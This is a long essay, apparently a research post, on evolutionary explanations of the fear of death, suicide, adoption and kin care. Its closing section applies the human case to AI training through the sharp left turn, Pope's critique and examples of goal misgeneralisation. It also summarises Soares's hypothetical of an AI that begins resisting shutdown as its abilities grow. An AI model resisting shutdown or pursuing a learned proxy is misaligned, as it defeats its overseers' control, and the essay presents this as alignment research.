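Crows show that an animal can learn a lot from a death without this understanding. The biologist John Marzluff reports in the CARTA abstracts that when crows discover a dead crow, they make the calls they normally use for predators, and others quickly gather. They later scold people they have seen with a dead crow and avoid the places where they saw those people. Animals can therefore learn from the deaths of others, which answers part of the original puzzle of how they could learn about death when none can learn from its own.

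In the same collection, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux questions whether the fear of death is a fear at all. He defines fear as a response to a present threat, and anxiety as a response to an uncertain future one. By these definitions, the fear of death is closer to anxiety, except on a deathbed. People can also show the bodily signs of fear without feeling afraid. A rabbit freezing at the sight of a hawk and a person lying awake thinking about death may therefore need different explanations.

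### Terror management theory

Terror management theory gives the fear of death itself a very large role. It draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought that much of human activity was an attempt to deny death. According to the theory, knowing that they will die could fill people with terror. They control this terror by holding to their culture's beliefs, which let them feel that they are valuable and that something of them will last. If the theory is right, the desire for status and loyalty to one's group would be partly defences against the fear of death.

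Navarrete and Fessler argued in 2005 that terror management theory was inconsistent with modern evolutionary biology, and Kirkpatrick and Navarrete published another evolutionary critique in 2006. *Is terror management theory dying?* (2006) summarises the 2005 critique. The critics argued that a general instinct to survive is too vague to be an adaptation, because selection favours survival only when it helps genes to spread. Salmon, for example, swim upriver to breed and then die. They also asked why selection would have produced such a disabling anxiety, since anxiety normally helps by making people deal with a danger. Navarrete and Fessler thought the experiments really showed people turning to their allies when they felt threatened, whatever the threat.

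Supporters of the theory replied in *On the compatibility of terror management theory* that more than 300 studies had confirmed its predictions. They also pointed out that their critics' alternative relied on a very general mechanism too. The salmon are a weak comparison, because humans breed over many years and their children need them for many more. For most of our ancestors, most of the time, staying alive helped spread their genes. This shows that a general fear of death would have been useful, but not that selection produced one.

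Varki thinks such a fear could even have been harmful. The first individuals to understand their own mortality might have put survival ahead of reproduction and left fewer descendants. Varki proposes that humans overcame this only because they also evolved a capacity to deny reality. He acknowledges that no experiment can directly test this theory.

The experimental evidence has also weakened. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own deaths preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than other participants did. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, tested more than 2,200 participants at 21 American labs and could not reproduce this effect, with or without help from the original authors. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), so there may have been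 no effect.

Klein and colleagues collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and they note that one of the original authors would not have run the study then. They accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates, but a theory about a basic human motive ought to hold during an election too.

A simpler claim, that writing about death keeps it in mind for a while, has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked people in 11 countries to write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then completed fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced more words related to death, especially if they did the task immediately. This doesn't show that people defend themselves against terror. *Putting the Terror in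 Terror Management Theory* reviews experiments in which reminders of death made some people more anxious. All three accounts predict that adults can find the thought of death upsetting, so these experiments can't show where the fear came from.

### Suicide and the will to live

If selection shaped the will to live according to inclusive fitness, the strength of that will should depend on a person's circumstances. In *Evolutionary limits to self-preservation*, the psychologist Denys de Catanzaro expressed this idea as a formula, which can be written as

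V = R + Σ rₖdₖ

where R is the number of further children a person can expect to have, dₖ is the difference that their staying alive makes to the number of children that relative k will have, and rₖ is their relatedness to that relative. Consider a grandmother who will have no more children herself but whose help allows each of her two daughters to raise one more. R is 0, and V is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so selection would still favour a will to live. In theory, V can fall below zero for someone who can have no more children and whose needs leave relatives with fewer. The formula concerns only the spread of genes and has no bearing on what anyone's life is worth.

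De Catanzaro tested the idea with surveys. The first (de Catanzaro, 1984) found that suicidal thoughts were moderately related to answers to questions concerning inclusive fitness, both among the general public and among students. Expecting poor health and feeling like a burden were among the answers most strongly related to suicidal thoughts. *Reproductive status, family interactions, and suicidal ideation* (de Catanzaro, 1995) surveyed the public in Ontario and several high-risk groups, including elderly people and psychiatric patients. Suicidal thoughts were especially closely correlated with feeling isolated and feeling like a burden on one's family. *Evaluation of an Evolutionary Model of Self-Preservation and Self-Destruction* (Brown and Dahlen) reported broadly similar results for 175 university students.

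These surveys measured thoughts and feelings only once, so they can't show that low reproductive prospects cause suicidal thoughts. Depression could easily produce both those thoughts and the feeling of being a burden. In *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide*, Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich (2013) point out that the vast majority of people who die by suicide had a mental disorder, and that depression probably makes people overestimate the burden they place on others. Psychologists who study suicide emphasise that people are mistaken, potentially fatally, when they believe their families would be better off without them. The theory also does little to explain suicide in healthy adolescents, who have almost all of their reproductive years ahead.

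Tests using other kinds of evidence have been less favourable. In *Testing two strategic models of suicidal behavior against the ethnographic record*, Syme examined 476 passages about suicide in anthropologists' accounts of different societies. The passages gave limited support to de Catanzaro's theory, which might apply mainly to older adults in harsh regions. They better fitted the theory that suicidal behaviour signals a serious need for help, particularly among younger, healthy adults. In *Three evolutionary theories of suicide and their irrelevance for individual suicides*, Lester searched suicide notes for the factors these theories emphasise and rarely found them. Aubin and colleagues call most of the evolutionary mechanisms they review "largely speculative".

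The instrumental account can explain the survey results without an inherited mechanism that tracks fitness. Someone who feels isolated and has lost hope may no longer see how staying alive could bring anything they want. But Aubin and colleagues also describe a psychological theory in which fear of death and pain often holds back people at risk of suicide, even when they want to die. If that is right, people have some protective fear that doesn't depend on their current reasons for living, and the instrumental account is incomplete. The theory treats fear of death and limited tolerance for pain as separate barriers, but an adult's fear of death could still have grown out of other fears.

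### Whom people would risk their lives for

In *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994) asked people whom they would help in imaginary situations. When lives were at stake, people favoured close relatives over distant ones, the young over the old, the healthy over the sick, the rich over the poor, and women before menopause over women after it. For everyday favours, they gave less weight to kinship and preferred to help the sick, the poor, and the very young or very old.

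This reversal is striking, because the life-or-death choices mostly favour those who could do more to spread the helper's genes. But people could have other reasons for some of these choices, such as loving close relatives more or thinking that a child has more life to lose. *Evolution and the Trolley Problem* (2010) criticises earlier studies, including this one, for having each participant judge several versions of a dilemma, which can draw attention to the differences between them. The participants were also only imagining what they would do, and many people might hesitate at a real river.

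*Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) examined interviews with people awarded the Carnegie Hero Medal for risking their lives to save others. Most described acting on impulse rather than overcoming fear by willpower. This counts against the idea that the fear of death is so strong that people must always struggle with it. However, the study included only people who had acted, and they were describing a few frantic moments from memory.

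Self-sacrifice can also lower a person's inclusive fitness. Suppose a young father can expect to have three more children, and his only child can expect to have three. If he dies to save the child, he loses three expected children and gains three expected grandchildren, which count half as much (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). By Hamilton's accounting he shouldn't do it, but many fathers would. Selection may have produced the love that moves him, but he is acting to save his child, not to increase his inclusive fitness.

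### One term or several?

The proxy bundle included "not dying" as a single term with its own weight. If survival matters only as a means, this is the wrong kind of term. Let W be the value that someone places on what they would lose by dying, and p the risk of death. The risk then costs them

p × W

A 1% risk of death is an expected loss of 0.7 if W is 70 and 1.4 if W is 140, so people with more to live for should give up more to avoid the same danger. A separate term for death with a fixed weight would make the expected loss the same for both, and adding it to the full loss of everything else could count part of that loss twice.

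Fears of particular dangers don't fit p × W either. Someone may be terrified on a glass floor they know is safe, then feel no fear when they light a cigarette. These fears depend on how a danger looks and feels, and each needs its own term because one can be strong while another is weak.

"Not dying" therefore seems to combine partly inherited fears with the value of everything a person needs to be alive for. People may also dread death itself, but the evidence from children, animals and adults can be explained without an inborn dread, and Turner's argument gives some reason to doubt that genes could produce one directly. People might still acquire one. Someone who has spent years staying safe for their children's sake may go on wanting to live after the children no longer need them, just as people come to value other things they first pursued as a means.

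## Adopted children and other constructed rewards

Many adoptive parents raise an unrelated child and want that child to be healthy, have friends and do well in life. The commenter who described people as maximising a bundle of proxies gave this as an example of a goal that people build by using learned concepts to modify an innate one. Such a goal is a constructed reward. But people might also come to love an unrelated child with little or no construction.

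### Hamilton's rule and unrelated children

Under Hamilton's rule, kinship alone can't account for adopting a stranger's child. Suppose a woman who raises the child has, on average, 0.5 fewer children of her own. If her relatedness to the child (r) is zero, then rb is zero however large the benefit to the child (b), which is less than the 0.5 she loses. A woman who can't have children doesn't lose any of her own by adopting, but she could have spent the same years helping her sister. If that help would have let her sister raise one more child, adopting instead reduces the woman's inclusive fitness by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

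Selection can, however, favour adopting a relative. Suppose the sister's son has a 60% chance of growing up if he stays at home and a 90% chance if he moves in with his aunt. The sister gains 0.3 of a surviving child. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so selection would favour taking him in if doing so reduced the aunt's own expected number of surviving children by less than 0.15.

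The rule concerns the average effect of a trait, so a tendency to care for babies can spread even if some of the babies are unrelated. In a simple example, women find themselves looking after 100 babies, 95 of them their own. Caring for a baby saves its life but leaves the woman with 0.3 fewer future children. Women who look after every baby gain 95 × 0.7 and lose 5 × 0.3, for a net gain of 65. More suspicious women turn away the five unrelated babies but also, by mistake, five of their own, so they gain only 90 × 0.7 = 63. Selection would favour the trusting women, and some unrelated children would benefit.

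### Four explanations

One explanation is that babies trigger care directly. Adults may find a small face, a cry and months of closeness rewarding no matter who the baby's parents are. If so, adults should bond with babies more easily than with older children, love should grow with time spent together, and beliefs about where the child came from should matter little. This explanation doesn't account for why couples spend years trying to adopt a child they have never met.

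Another explanation is that people learn the concept of "my child" and come to value whoever falls under it. They might learn it from their own parents, younger siblings or stories. If so, someone can start to care about an adopted child before meeting them, just as expectant parents care about a baby they haven't seen. This explanation also predicts that two adults who spend equal time with the same child may treat them quite differently if only one adult thinks of the child as theirs.

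People may also choose to love a child. A couple with one biological and one adopted child may think it wrong to favour either. This belief should lead them to treat the children equally in things they decide deliberately, such as school fees, but not necessarily in how patient they are at the end of a long day.

Finally, adoption may bring benefits that an outsider overlooks. The child may be a relative, work on the farm, look after the adoptive parents in old age or strengthen a tie with another family. If so, we would expect people to prefer to adopt kin, and those with few children of their own to adopt most often.

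These explanations can all be true of the same family. A woman might decide to adopt because she wants a child, become attached to the baby through holding him, and deliberately leave him an equal share of the house.

### How people recognise their siblings

Nobody can see genes, so people need other signs of who their relatives are. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue that people can't learn which signs to trust, because to check a sign they would already have to know who was related to whom. They propose that selection built in at least two. A child who sees their mother caring for a newborn treats the baby as a sibling. Younger siblings can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, so they go by how long the two lived together while growing up. The brain combines these signs into an estimate of relatedness for each familiar person,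 and the estimate affects both generosity and sexual aversion toward that person.

Lieberman and colleagues tested this on more than 600 people. Some reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated how disgusting they would find sex with a sibling. When people had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, their generosity correlated at 0.41 with the number of years they had lived together. When they had, generosity was high and its correlation with years lived together was close to zero. Living together for about 14 to 18 years seemed to have the same effect as having seen their mother care for the newborn.

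Some participants had older stepsiblings or adoptive siblings, whom they knew to be unrelated. Years of living together still correlated with generosity (0.38) and, among men, with disgust (0.47). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the signs of kinship override people's beliefs when the two conflict.

That conclusion is too strong for generosity. The two correlations come from only 22 and 16 pairs of siblings. In a larger group of 162 pairs, belief predicted younger siblings' generosity toward older ones better than years of living together did. The correlation was 0.29 for belief after controlling for years together, and 0.12 for years together after controlling for belief. Years together predicted sexual aversion better than belief did. People may therefore be unable to make themselves desire someone they grew up with, but their beliefs about a sibling do seem to affect how kindly they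 treat that sibling.

Parents have signs of relatedness that siblings lack, since a mother knows whether she gave birth. But in embryo donation, the mother gives birth to a child who is genetically unrelated to her. *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?* (Segal, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 21 such families, which found parenting as good as in families who had used IVF with their own eggs and sperm. The parents who had used donated embryos were no more positive towards their children than adoptive parents, so pregnancy didn't seem to make much difference. With so few families, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

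### Adopting relatives

The best evidence for hidden benefits comes from the Pacific islands, where adoption has been far more common than in the United States. According to *Demythologizing Adoption* (2008), researchers found that most adoptions in Oceania took place between close kin, usually groups of siblings. An adopted child in Micronesia gains additional parents, whereas one in America or Europe usually exchanges one family for another. Flinn (1985), in *Adoption and Migration from Pulap, Caroline Islands*, describes adoption as one of many ways relatives share resources, and says it can revive ties that have lapsed. On Chuuk, also in the Caroline Islands, adoption often moved children from large families to couples with few or none.

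The anthropologist Joan Silk reviewed research on Oceania in 1980. As Segal and colleagues summarise it, adopters in traditional societies are often older or childless and take in relatives' children whose parents can't easily raise them. But families with both biological and adopted children gave more land to the biological ones. This fits Hamilton's rule, since a nephew is a closer relative than a stranger but not as close as a son. The families may also simply have been dividing land fairly, if adopted children still had a claim on their first parents' land.

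Kinship explains much less about adoption in rich countries. A Pearson textbook reports that about half of the more than 100,000 legal adoptions a year in the United States in the 1990s were of relatives. More recently, Segal and colleagues reported that 59% of adopted children were unrelated to their new parents. Those parents might still gain company or help in old age, but people who had done less for the child would gain these too. Raising a child from another continent is an expensive way to get help, and it creates no alliance with the child's first family if the two families never meet.

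Other animals adopt too. Red squirrels in the Yukon have occasionally taken in orphans. In the known cases, the adoptive mother was a relative, and the benefit to the orphan, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeded the harm to her own litter. Kinship explains less among apes. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, about half the chimpanzees that adopted orphans were males, and only one of those males was the orphan's father. In the Congo, two female bonobos adopted infants from other groups. Bonobos presumably don't know what adoption is or worry about treating children fairly, so these cases suggest that infants can trigger care largely without such ideas.

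*Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring* (Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch, 2020) objects to calling human adoption a "misfire", partly because so many primates can do it. It adds that in our ancestors' small communities, most adopted children would have been at least distant relatives. That may explain how the capacity evolved, but it doesn't mean that adopting a stranger's child raises fitness now. "Misfire" is a reasonable word for that narrower point, as long as nobody takes it to mean that adoptive parents' love is a mistake.

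### How adoptive parents and stepparents treat children

If genetic relatedness governed parental care directly, adopted children and stepchildren should do equally badly. In 2007, the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared several kinds of American family. Adoptive parents invested more in their children than other parents, partly because they had more money and education. When the sociologists adjusted for these differences, adoptive and biological parents were similar on most measures, but adoptive parents still did some activities with their children more often, such as playing games and building things. The sociologists proposed that adoptive parents compensate for the missing biological tie and for the stigma they expect.

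Adoptive parents are an unusual group, however. They have generally wanted a child for a long time, and agencies have checked their homes and finances, so differences between them and other parents may reflect this selection rather than adoption itself. Comparing adopted and biological children within a family is more informative, because the same parents are raising both.

Gibson (2009), in *Differential parental investment in families with both adopted and genetic children*, found that American parents invested more in the education and personal needs of their adopted children, although kin selection predicts that parents will favour their genetic children. Segal and colleagues point out that the genetic children later had more years of education and better mental health, so the parents may have invested more in the adopted children because they needed more help, not because they loved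 them more.

In American surveys from 2007 to 2018, however, parents with both adopted and biological children spent less time each day with the adopted child, including less time alone together. For nine in ten children in these families, either all the siblings went to private school or none did, but where siblings differed, the adopted child was less likely to go. Parents seem to have been fairer with schooling, which involves a few large decisions, than with their time, which involves many small ones. The explanation based on choice would predict this, although differences in the children's ages and needs could also cause it.

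Stepchildren do worse on average. Segal and colleagues cite Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's finding that stepchildren were 40 times as likely to suffer physical abuse as children living with their biological parents, and up to 100 times as likely to be killed by a stepparent. These ratios are alarming, but they compare rare events. If one child in a million were killed by a parent in biological families and 100 in a million were killed by a stepparent in stepfamilies, 99.99% of stepchildren would not be killed this way. The ratios are therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary stepfather feels about his stepchild.

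They also compare different households, and people who become stepparents may differ from other parents in income, age or how much they wanted children. *Men's financial expenditures on children* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 2001) examined spending on 635 children in Albuquerque. Men who had both genetic children and stepchildren with their current partners invested similarly in both. The differences between children from current and past relationships were larger in comparisons of this kind. Differences between the people who become stepparents and those who don't may therefore account for part of stepchildren's disadvantage, at least in money, though the study doesn't address violence.

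Tanskanen and colleagues compared biological, adopted and stepchildren, using two sets of European surveys with about 27,000 and 30,000 pairs of grandparents and adult children. Grandparents were less likely to provide childcare for stepchildren than for biological children, but did as much for adopted children as for biological ones. This held for both grandmothers and grandfathers. Some of the adopted children were relatives, and families who adopt may have unusually supportive grandparents. But in rich countries, unrelated adoptees usually outnumber related ones, so shared genes are unlikely to explain the whole result.

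A common explanation for the contrast is that people adopt because they want a child but acquire stepchildren because they want a partner. A man may be kind to his girlfriend's daughter mainly to please her mother. He can live with the girl for years while thinking of her as someone else's, which fits the idea of a learned concept of "my child" better than a theory in which closeness alone triggers care. But stepchildren are often no longer babies when they meet the stepparent, and they may already have a father they love, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept.

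### Unrelated children of the same age

To make the comparison more exact, Segal and colleagues studied "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age who grow up together. Both children had to join the family before their first birthday, be no more than nine months apart in age and, once old enough, be in the same school year. Of the 135 pairs, 41 had one biological and one adopted child, and 94 had two adopted children. Parents, mostly mothers, chose adjectives to describe each child and completed a checklist of behaviour problems.

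| Average score in the 41 mixed pairs | Adopted child | Biological child |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable traits | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| Disruptive behaviour | 50.2 | 47.0 |

The parents did not rate the two children differently for favourable traits, such as being orderly or logical. Segal and colleagues suggest that parents take credit for an adopted child's good qualities and attribute the bad ones to events or a background they couldn't control.

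The adopted children may actually have behaved worse. They might have inherited different tendencies from their biological parents, or found it hard to live beside a sibling who looked like everyone else in the family. The study had no teachers' ratings to compare with the parents'. A mother who ticks "arrogant" for her son doesn't necessarily love him less, so these scores are poor evidence about love.

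Comparing families makes favouritism look less likely to be a general feature of adoption. Parents with two adopted children rated them about as well as the other parents rated their biological children. The children in mixed pairs, taken together, received more unfavourable ratings than those in pairs with two adopted children. Raising a biological and an adopted child of the same age may be difficult, perhaps because parents worry about being fair.

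Ideally, a study would include parents who wrongly believed that both children were biologically theirs. This has happened about seven times, when a hospital accidentally swapped one of a pair of twins for another baby. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but Segal and colleagues report that the parents loved both children and never doubted that they were twins, although they described a different relationship with each. If so, parents don't need shared genes to love a child they have raised from birth and believe to be their own. The cases can't show whether raising the child or believing it is theirs matters more, because those parents did both.

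### Imagined children

Psychologists have tried to isolate belief by asking people to imagine a child. These experiments use the finding that people remember a word better after judging how useful the thing it names would be for survival.

Bonin, Gelin and colleagues (2019), in *Survival Processing of the Selfish Gene?*, divided 240 female students without children into four groups. One group imagined being stranded in grassland and rated 30 words for relevance to their own survival. Two others imagined keeping a weak child alive there, either their own or an orphan they had taken in. The fourth group rated how pleasant the words were. In a surprise test a few minutes later, the women who had imagined their own child remembered more words than those who had imagined an orphan, by 0.58 standard deviations. The orphan group did no better than the group that had rated pleasantness.

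Seitz, Polack and Miller (2020), in *Adaptive Memory*, found across four experiments that changing only whether a child was described as biological or adopted could affect memory. People remembered things better after considering them in relation to the biological child. However, Krause, Trevino and colleagues (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness does not Impact the Survival Processing Effect*, found no memory advantage for relatives in four experiments. In the first, students remembered an average of 21.4 out of 32 words after imagining survival with their family and 20.9 after imagining it with unrelated people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Krause and colleagues didn't compare biological with adopted children, so their results don't directly contradict those of Seitz and colleagues.

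If the difference is real, a word such as "biological" can affect how people process a scene even when no child is present. It doesn't show that adoptive parents care less, because the students had never cared for the orphan, and 19-year-olds may have much clearer ideas about having a baby than about adopting one. In a separate survey of 84 students, Bonin and colleagues found that women without children were more willing to help a child of their own than an unrelated orphan, but about as willing to help the orphan as to help a cousin.

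### Does relatedness or nurture make someone kin?

Anthropologists have argued for decades about how far kinship depends on biology. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology says the discipline is reluctant to rank biological kinship above social kinship, and sides with Émile Durkheim's view that kinship is social or it is nothing. When an anthropologist tried to collect family trees among the Hoti of Venezuela, people replied that only affection linked parents to children. In 1976 Marshall Sahlins wrote that people's categories of near and distant kin vary independently of genealogy. Daly and two colleagues replied in 1997 that there is no society where these categories are independent of genealogy.

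Using the word "adoption" also risks assuming the answer. In 1970, the anthropologist Vern Carroll asked whether it was the right term for Pacific customs that only partly resemble American ones. If sharing children among several households is an ordinary part of family life, it makes little sense to ask why people accept a substitute for a "real" child.

Some of the dispute comes from confusing why a behaviour exists with how it works. Hamilton's rule doesn't require anybody to detect genes or to think that blood matters. People could end up helping relatives because they help those who fed them or grew up beside them, who for most of human history would often have been kin. Hamilton wrote in 1987 that he did not expect animals to have an innate ability to recognise kin for social purposes other than mating. Even if the Hoti are right about what binds a family together, that doesn't cast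 doubt on Hamilton's rule.

The two sides still disagree about facts. If only nurture mattered, societies would have no particular reason to give adopted children less land than biological ones, and parents who raised an adopted child and a biological child from infancy should feel the same about both. Evidence from Oceania and from mixed families suggests that relatedness, or at least the belief in it, often makes some difference. But that difference is usually much smaller than the difference between a child a couple is raising and one they have never met.

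### Pets, fictional characters and causes

People care for things that could never be their children. A kitten has large eyes, cries when it is hungry and falls asleep on its owner's lap, so it may trigger some of the same responses as a baby. Knowing that it is a cat hardly seems to weaken these responses, but it does affect what the owner wants for it. Someone who calls a cat "my baby" hopes it will be comfortable, but doesn't hope it will learn to read. The warmth may come from the innate response, while a learned concept of cats determines what counts as a good life for one.

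Readers can grieve for a character they know never existed. One experiment that Bonin and colleagues cite found the survival effect on memory even when people considered a cartoon character's survival. If the human reward function responds to thoughts, as Byrnes proposes, a vivid story could move people without their believing it. Belief still limits what they do, so a reader may cry over a starving orphan in a novel but won't try to send food.

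Causes have no face or voice for an innate detector to respond to, yet somebody might devote thirty years to saving a dying language. They may have begun by loving a grandmother who spoke it, then enjoyed the company of other speakers, and eventually come to want the language to survive even among people they will never meet. Credit assignment can explain each of these steps. The resulting goal is a constructed reward in the fullest sense, because nearly everything about it depends on learned concepts. But the objection to shard theory applies here too, since the explanation doesn't predict which causes people will take up.

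### What adoption means for the proxy bundle

Adoption and the rarity of sperm donation both make sense if "children's success" in the proxy bundle means the success of the children people regard as their own. If it meant the success of genetic children, adoption would refute the proxy bundle, because a couple may spend years and most of their savings bringing up a child who shares none of their genes. It would also be hard to explain why so few men donate sperm.

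A defender of the bundle would do better to keep one term for children and treat "my child" as a learned concept that babies and closeness help to form. Adding separate terms for adopted children, cats, characters in novels and endangered languages would soon make the list cover nearly everything people care about. Pets can trigger part of the same response as children. Explaining why people care about causes, such as saving endangered languages, probably requires a theory of how people come to value new things, which the bundle doesn't include.

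This makes the bundle harder to test, because whether someone regards a child as their own could become another thing theorists infer from behavior. Researchers could avoid this by asking new adoptive parents and stepparents how much they think of the child as theirs, then recording the time and money they spend on the child over the following years. If the answers predicted later care among people who had spent equally long with a child of the same age, that would support the learned concept. If only the hours together mattered, the innate response to closeness would explain most of the care, and wanting an adopted child to succeed would be less of a construction than the 2022 comment suggested.

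## What the human case shows about training AI systems

Learning about AI from human evolution first requires deciding which part of AI development corresponds to natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues compare natural selection to a training run, and a person to the trained model. Selection kept genomes with high fitness, much as training keeps parameters that score well.

Steve Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, prefers a different mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write before training begins. For an agent that will learn to play Pac-Man, this code contains a learning algorithm and a reward function but no knowledge of how to play. A human lifetime corresponds to the training run, and natural selection corresponds to the developers.

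| Human case | Evolution as the training run | Evolution as the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural selection** | Training procedure | Developers |
| **Genome** | Model's parameters | Training code and reward function |
| **Learning within a lifetime** | Whatever the model learns in use | Training run |
| **Adult** | Model in use | Trained model |
| **Where goals can go wrong** | Between the training score and the model's goals | Between the developers' intentions and the reward function, and between the reward function and the model's goals |

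If evolution is compared to training, a man who never thinks of donating sperm is like a trained model that does not pursue its training objective. If learning within his lifetime is compared to training instead, he may be doing roughly what he learned to do from his reward function, and the gap is between that function and fitness.

Byrnes illustrates the second mapping with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a learning algorithm, makes injuries painful and sugar pleasant, tests the design in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring video games instead of the landscape. Her design worked where she tested it, but people's inventions then changed their environment. The story doesn't establish how disappointed Ev should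 be, because Byrnes could give her any goal that fits the original design. It does show that a designer can write every detail of a reward function and still not foresee what it will lead to.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known use of the analogy comes from Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects AI systems at some point to master things far beyond their training, as humans reached the Moon although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the systems' good behaviour will not survive it. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't yet reason about genes, so they couldn't have done either for their genes' sake. Modern people can reason about genes, but they kept the old motives and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having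 children.

Soares argues that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. For example, an engineer with false beliefs about steel will see bridges fall down, whatever the bridges are for, but nothing comparable corrects an engineer who wants to build the wrong bridge.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI follows instructions, lets certain characters remove it from the game and answers moral questions correctly. When its abilities suddenly improve, it still reasons well but starts to resist being switched off, because that would interfere with almost any goal. Its correct moral answers don't reassure Soares. He argues that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a cleverer chimp more likely to give up hunger and eat purely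 to spread its genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar case for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Selection favoured eating energy-rich food. People ended up with a taste for sweetness and eventually invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will want by looking at what its developers train it to do.

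The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book, accepted that evolution proves such gaps are possible but thought developers were in a much better position. No one was guiding evolution to produce people who would maximise fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers do want AI to behave well in unfamiliar situations. They can test a model in many environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, shape it in detail, and partly see what happens inside it. These are real advantages, though testing helps only if a model with the wrong goal behaves differently in the tests. Soares concedes that developers can foresee problems and adjust their training, but doubts that current proposals are enough.

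### Pope's case against the analogy

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people's abilities grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In other animals, Pope writes, what an individual learns is lost when it dies. If human culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as genes changed. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and then slightly adjust the code, so they can't get a similar jump by starting to preserve lost learning.

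Critics dispute this history. Many animals pass on some of what they learn through teaching or imitation. In certain areas of monkeys' brains, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Critics find it odd that animals with these abilities made so little use of them if passing on knowledge was so valuable. Perhaps culture mattered because it was a new kind of evolution, which produced useful practices like making fire and trading faster than genetic evolution could. Pope's defenders can reply that speech conveys far more than imitation, including why a technique works. This dispute matters for how suddenly AI's abilities might grow, but much less for what goals AIs will have.

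Pope's argument about goals is more relevant here. Nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment, although people often describe it as where evolution trained humans and the modern world as where it deployed them. Every brain starts learning afresh, so a Pleistocene forager and an office worker are like two separate training runs on different data, and it isn't surprising that they behave differently. Selection could influence their values only through the learning process and the rewards, and it couldn't favour rewards that led people to value genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept. By contrast, gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, directly changes the network itself.

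In the comments on So8res's post, James Payor replied that gradient descent, like evolution, selects for results regardless of how they are produced. It has no separate values module to adjust, and makes whatever small changes improve the score. Payor therefore expects it to build up a cognitive mess, much as evolution did. Pope answered that the key difference is the number of levels. As Alex Flint put it, evolution changes a blueprint that grows into an agent, whereas training changes the agent itself.

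Pope is right that this gives developers far more influence over a model than selection had over any child, but it doesn't solve the problem Payor raised. Although gradient descent could adjust every connection in the agent's network, the mazes where every door was red provided no basis for favouring doors over red things.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the idea of separate training runs less comforting than Pope does. He argues that if people's values depend so heavily on the data and conditions of their learning, an AI's values will too, and developers keep changing the training data and conditions as they build more capable models. He also argues that the human outcome must be some evidence about AI, because we would surely be more optimistic about AI if people had turned out to consciously pursue genetic fitness.

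Pope considers it close to impossible that humans would have ended up with inclusive genetic fitness as their goal. Given how evolution works, people would have acquired other goals whether or not training processes in general tend to produce gaps between what they select for and the goals that result, so we can't infer from the human case whether they do.

How much the human case should change someone's mind depends on what they already believed. It shows that selecting hard for something doesn't always produce agents who want it, so anyone who assumed otherwise should reconsider. But someone who already understands why selection worked through proxies learns little more from the outcome, and would do better to ask whether the same causes operate in AI training, a question that experiments can help answer.

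### Models that learned a proxy

In an experiment Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. Højmark and colleagues also mention a system from 2018 that was supposed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

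In both cases training changed the network directly, so a network can learn a proxy without the two levels of optimisation that Pope emphasises. The usual remedy is to vary the training so that pursuing the proxy doesn't always achieve the goal, for instance by putting the coin in different places.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how such things spread, using an equation that George Price devised for natural selection. Biologists also use it to derive the general form of Hamilton's rule. Leaving out changes that occur when a trait passes from one generation to the next, it is

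change in average trait = Cov(w, s) / average w

where s is how strongly an individual shows the trait and w is its fitness. For a language model, the individuals are possible answers, and w reflects how much training reinforces each one.

Training that rewards only correctness can also make a model's answers more confident in tone. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five of them in a confident tone. Four of the five confident answers are correct, compared with two of the other five. If the next set of answers copied the six correct ones in equal numbers, the share of confident answers would rise from 50% to 67%. The equation gives the same increase, 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17.

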